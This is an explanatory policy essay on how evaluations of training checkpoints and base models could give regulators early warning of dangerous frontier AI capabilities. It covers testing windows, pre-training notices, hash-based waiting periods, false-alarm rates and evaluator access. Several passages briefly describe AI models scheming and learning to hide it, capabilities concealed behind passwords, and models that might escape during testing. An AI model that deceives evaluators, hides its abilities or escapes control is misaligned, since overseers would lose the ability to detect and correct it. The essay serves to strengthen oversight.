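A review of the completed base model would probably give a few days to a few weeks of warning before the post-trained model was ready to use. It would give no warning of a theft. This estimate is rough because frontier developers don't publish their training calendars and no one appears to have measured how often tests of base checkpoints are right.

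### From saved file to usable warning

Lead time starts when the reviewer has a result and someone has decided what to do about it, which can be long after the developer saves the checkpoint:

lead time = time until someone can use the capability − time to test − time to decide

For Olmo 3, testing, deciding and acting would all have to fit into the nine days between the base model (day 47) and the finished one (day 56). Automated tests that took two days would leave seven days to decide and act. A thorough evaluation would not fit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluation that began on day 47 and took 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, would end on day 75, 19 days after the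 model was finished. To end by day 56, it would have to begin by day 28, which is too early for a useful agent test.

Outside testers often get much less than 20 business days, even with nearly finished models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the longest documented period for a recent model was apparently METR's with GPT-5. METR got access four weeks before the August 2025 release and shared preliminary results six days before it.

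Post-training probably takes longer for a frontier model than it did for Olmo 3. If it took 90 days, a four-week evaluation and two weeks of deliberation would still leave 48 days of warning. But a thief could use the capability as soon as the checkpoint file exists. The developer therefore has to secure the weights before the capability appears, which requires forecasting the capability as well as testing for it.

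### How fast a threshold can pass

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.2 in the four weeks of a full evaluation, 1.5 in two months and 1.8 in three.

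The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of difficult tasks with checkable answers. If a developer had set a capability threshold of 40 hours, about a working week, the trend would have reached it in roughly two months. A regulator that reviewed models every quarter could find the leading model well below the threshold at one review and well above it at the next.

This trend comes from comparing different public models, mostly on software tasks, so it can't show how fast one model changes between checkpoints. A model can change much faster within a training run. For example, one model's success at software repair nearly tripled in a single training stage. Companies also have unreleased models that are more capable than the public ones.

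Models' hacking ability has improved at least as quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and on December 1 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra launched in early September, so the model existed within about five months of the April result.

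According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The network had no defenders watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers also turned off the model's safeguards, so the result is more relevant to what someone could do with a stolen model than to what an ordinary customer could do.

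A reviewer could not have told from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone how close its successors were, which is another reason to score each stage of an attack. Regulators also need harder tests ready in advance, because building one after a model passes the old test uses up lead time.

People disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's outside assessment of the company to argue that it already has. A disagreement like this can take up the whole warning period unless the company and its reviewers agree in advance on what evidence will count.

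### Telling officials before training starts

The earliest possible warning is a notice that a run is about to begin. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate, and to share details too sensitive for the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what that could include:

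- the expected start and end dates, and the planned amount of computation
- a description of the pretraining data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains
- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor the model during training
- the location and security of the computing cluster
- who will test the model, and how long they will have

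With the dates, a government institute could reserve staff and build tests before the model existed, and security agencies could help protect the cluster. Officials could also compare the answers and ask, for example, why a company planning an enormous run predicted only a small gain in capability.

Belfield thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, because a company planning such a run already has all this information. For a run as long as Olmo 3's, a notice before the first day would give at least 56 days of warning, far more than any test of the base model would. But the warning would be based on a forecast, and a model can exceed its developer's trend, as Mythos Preview did.

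Belfield's list would be more useful for early warning if it also gave the dates when agent or security data will enter training, so officials could schedule tests around them. EU law already requires early notice of some large runs, but with much less detail.

### Following a run from the inside

In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments", which examine how a model developed during post-training as well as how it turned out. In the simplest form, evaluators test checkpoints. With deeper access, they inspect the training data and records of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They can also review a log of the developer's decisions, such as what staff did after they saw the model cheating.

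The proposal is mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo expects scheming to be easiest to detect partway through post-training, when the model still has to reason openly about how to deceive. By the end, the model may have learned to hide its scheming. Apollo considers scheming unlikely to arise in pretraining, so the proposed assessments would add little to a review of what a base model is inclined to do.

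Dangerous capabilities usually remain in the finished model, where a good test can find them, so the benefit of testing earlier is time. Testing earlier could also be safer if the finished model might escape or attack real systems during its own evaluation, because a weaker checkpoint could reveal the problem while testing was still manageable.

The data inspections would be the most valuable part for judging base checkpoints. An evaluator who found a large set of exploit-writing exercises set aside for post-training would know that a low hacking score would soon be outdated. Inspection could also reveal a capability that the developer had locked behind a password, since the training data would have to contain the password.

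Apollo suggests that developers could start now by running an outside evaluator's fixed set of tests on their own checkpoints and sending back the transcripts. This would protect the weights, but it's a poor way to find hidden capabilities, because an evaluator who can't try another prompt format may mistake a formatting failure for a lack of skill. For hacking and biology, the evaluator should be able to query the checkpoint directly and adjust the tests.

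### Fingerprints and waiting periods

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a rule that would guarantee time for testing. A developer would regularly save checkpoints during training and send an auditor a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. Without having held the weights, the auditor could later confirm which version the developer had tested.

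After filing the hash, the company would have to wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and could rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to surface. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

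Training could continue during the wait. Wang rejects a version that would block it, partly because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Letting training continue makes the rule easier for developers to accept, but the model being tested could be well out of date by the end of the wait. In 60 days, a developer could complete a training run as long as Olmo 3's.

The rule would apply to a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, including a base model, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A base model would rarely trigger it, because base models usually do worse on agent tasks than the previous generation's finished assistant, even when they will be much stronger after post-training. The comparison would work better if auditors kept scores for earlier base models and compared new base models with those.

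Wang's proposal would therefore give the most reliable warning about finished models before internal use. A 10-day wait would be too short for the four-week evaluation in the EU Code, while a 90-day wait would leave about two months after the evaluation. Neither wait would protect the checkpoint from theft.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Extra warning time helps only if the test is accurate enough to act on. In an invented example, 10 percent of training runs lead to a dangerous finished model. A checkpoint test catches 70 percent of those runs but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones.

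Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. The test correctly flags 70 dangerous runs and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, so an alarm is right 70 times in 160, or 44 percent of the time. The other 840 runs get a clear result, and 30 of them are dangerous, which is a remaining risk of 3.6 percent. In general, if b is the share of dangerous runs, s the share of those that the test catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

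chance that an alarm is right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

risk after a clear result = b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

The table varies the invented numbers.

| Case | Dangerous runs | Caught | False alarms | Alarm is right | Risk after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 70% | 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
| Weak elicitation, same false-alarm rate | 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
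| Weak elicitation, fewer false alarms | 10% | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7.4% |
| Danger is common | 50% | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

Under-elicitation makes a clear result much less reassuring. In the second row, such a result lowers the risk only from 10 percent to 8. The third row may be more realistic, because weak prompting lowers every model's score and so produces fewer alarms, both true and false. The test in that row misses 70 of the 100 dangerous runs, though a regulator might still be pleased with it because most of its alarms are correct.

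The last row may be closer to the current situation in hacking, because once a company's newest model has crossed a threshold, its next large model will probably cross it too. In that case, even if a fairly good test finds no dangerous capability, there is still a one-in-four chance that the model has it. It would be better to prepare the safeguards in advance than to rely on a test to rule out the danger.

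An alarm that is right 44 percent of the time justifies a closer look, but it is a weak reason to stop a very expensive run. Suppose a second test catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs among the 160 flagged ones and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would confirm 63 dangerous runs and, on average, 4.5 harmless ones, so 93 percent of the confirmed alarms would be correct. It would also miss 7 dangerous runs, in addition to any the first test missed.

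Using two tests works if they make different mistakes. Repeating the same test at every checkpoint helps less, because a prompt format that fails to reveal hacking skill at one checkpoint will probably fail at the next one too.

### What access a reviewer would need

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluator access into what testers can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have, then combine these into three levels. At AL1, testers can send the model prompts and read its answers. AL2 also lets them fine-tune the model, control sampling, and see the probabilities of output tokens. AL3 adds full access to the model's internal activations.

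AL1 includes checkpoints and suits those that already behave like assistants, but it would rule out several of the most useful tests of a base model.

| What the reviewer wants to do | What it requires | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the checkpoint attempt a task many times | Unlimited prompts and raw text output | AL1, if the developer sets no tight usage limit |
| Compare the probabilities of answers | Token probabilities | AL2 |
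| Fine-tune the checkpoint briefly before testing | Training on the reviewer's own data | AL2 |
| Train a probe | Internal activations | AL3 |
| Judge what later training will add | A detailed breakdown of the training data | AL3 |

A reviewer could do most of the review with AL2 model access, but would also need the training data information that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. They allow access levels to be combined in this way. They think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 access today, though they found none that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

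Even AL3 would not give the reviewer enough information to set a safety margin. The reviewer would also need the training schedule and scores for the developer's earlier base models and their finished versions.

Twenty business days may also be too long for a single checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much in that time that testers evaluate a model quite different from the one the company deploys. A practical compromise would be to run short automated tests on many checkpoints, and use the longer evaluation on the completed base model or on any checkpoint with worrying short-test results.

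### Cost and delay

Testing a copy of a checkpoint doesn't have to interrupt training. It uses some computing power and staff time, but the developer keeps its schedule unless an alarm leads to a pause. Waiting periods are more disruptive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

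Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays would be this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker.

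Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The two estimates come from the same group's modeling, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Critics who want a real slowdown find these delays far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the policy to braking slightly near a cliff when the driver should stop the car. For testing, though, 60 days is plenty, since it's about twice as long as the evaluation period in the EU Code, while 14 days is only half as long. The delays would also have to cover internal use to give much early warning. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying only the public release while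 a company keeps developing a model and using it internally.

### Secrets and selective evidence

Companies worry that reviewers will leak their methods. This concern is partly justified, since token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design. A tester who learns an important training technique will also still know it when working with a competitor.

Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, giving testers temporary accounts, recording what they do and having them sign confidentiality agreements. Bulk data is fairly easy to protect this way because the developer can limit how much leaves its computers, but a single valuable idea is harder.

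Secrecy can also limit what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. A regulator could reasonably insist on seeing the full version in confidence, because otherwise it would have to act on a conclusion it couldn't check.

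A developer could also show reviewers only its less alarming checkpoints. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Filing checkpoint hashes on a fixed schedule would make it harder to swap a checkpoint later, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had filed a hash for every checkpoint.

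Letting the auditor choose checkpoints at random would help, but it could easily miss a skill that appears late in training. Suppose a developer files 50 checkpoints and a dangerous skill appears only in the last five. An auditor who picks five at random has a 42 percent chance of choosing at least one that shows the skill. A better rule would require tests of the completed base model, the checkpoints around each major change in the training data, and a few others chosen at random.

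People working inside the company could check whether the list of checkpoint hashes was complete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could compare the hashes with the training logs and notice if a week of checkpoints was missing. Their independence would depend on who paid them and whether the company could remove them.

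### When nobody can act on the warning

A correct alarm may accomplish little if the reviewer has no authority, and most government testers today have none. Amodei proposes that governments be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that limits arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving governments this power but expects disputes over their judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature. An alarm that is wrong more than half the time would be especially easy to challenge.

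A developer's first response could be to move the weights to a more secure system, restrict who can use the model or run a second test. These steps are easier to justify than a ban when the evidence is uncertain. A government could also warn likely targets of an attack. The developer and the regulator should agree on these steps before the run begins, and specify which score triggers each one, so that they don't waste the lead time.

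### New models from old base models

A company can also build a dangerous model without a new pretraining run. It can take a base model that passed review a year ago and train it with longer reinforcement learning, better agent data or the outputs of a stronger model. Olmo 3.1 came from extending an existing post-training run by 21 days. In such cases, a review tied to pretraining would give no new warning, and the lead time could be no longer than the new round of post-training.

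Wang's rule would partly solve this, because a new checkpoint gets a new hash and the family is covered once its abilities rise far enough. A regulator could also require developers to record which base model each new version came from. The reviewer could then fine-tune that base model on the new data and repeat the hacking tests before the developer begins the full run.
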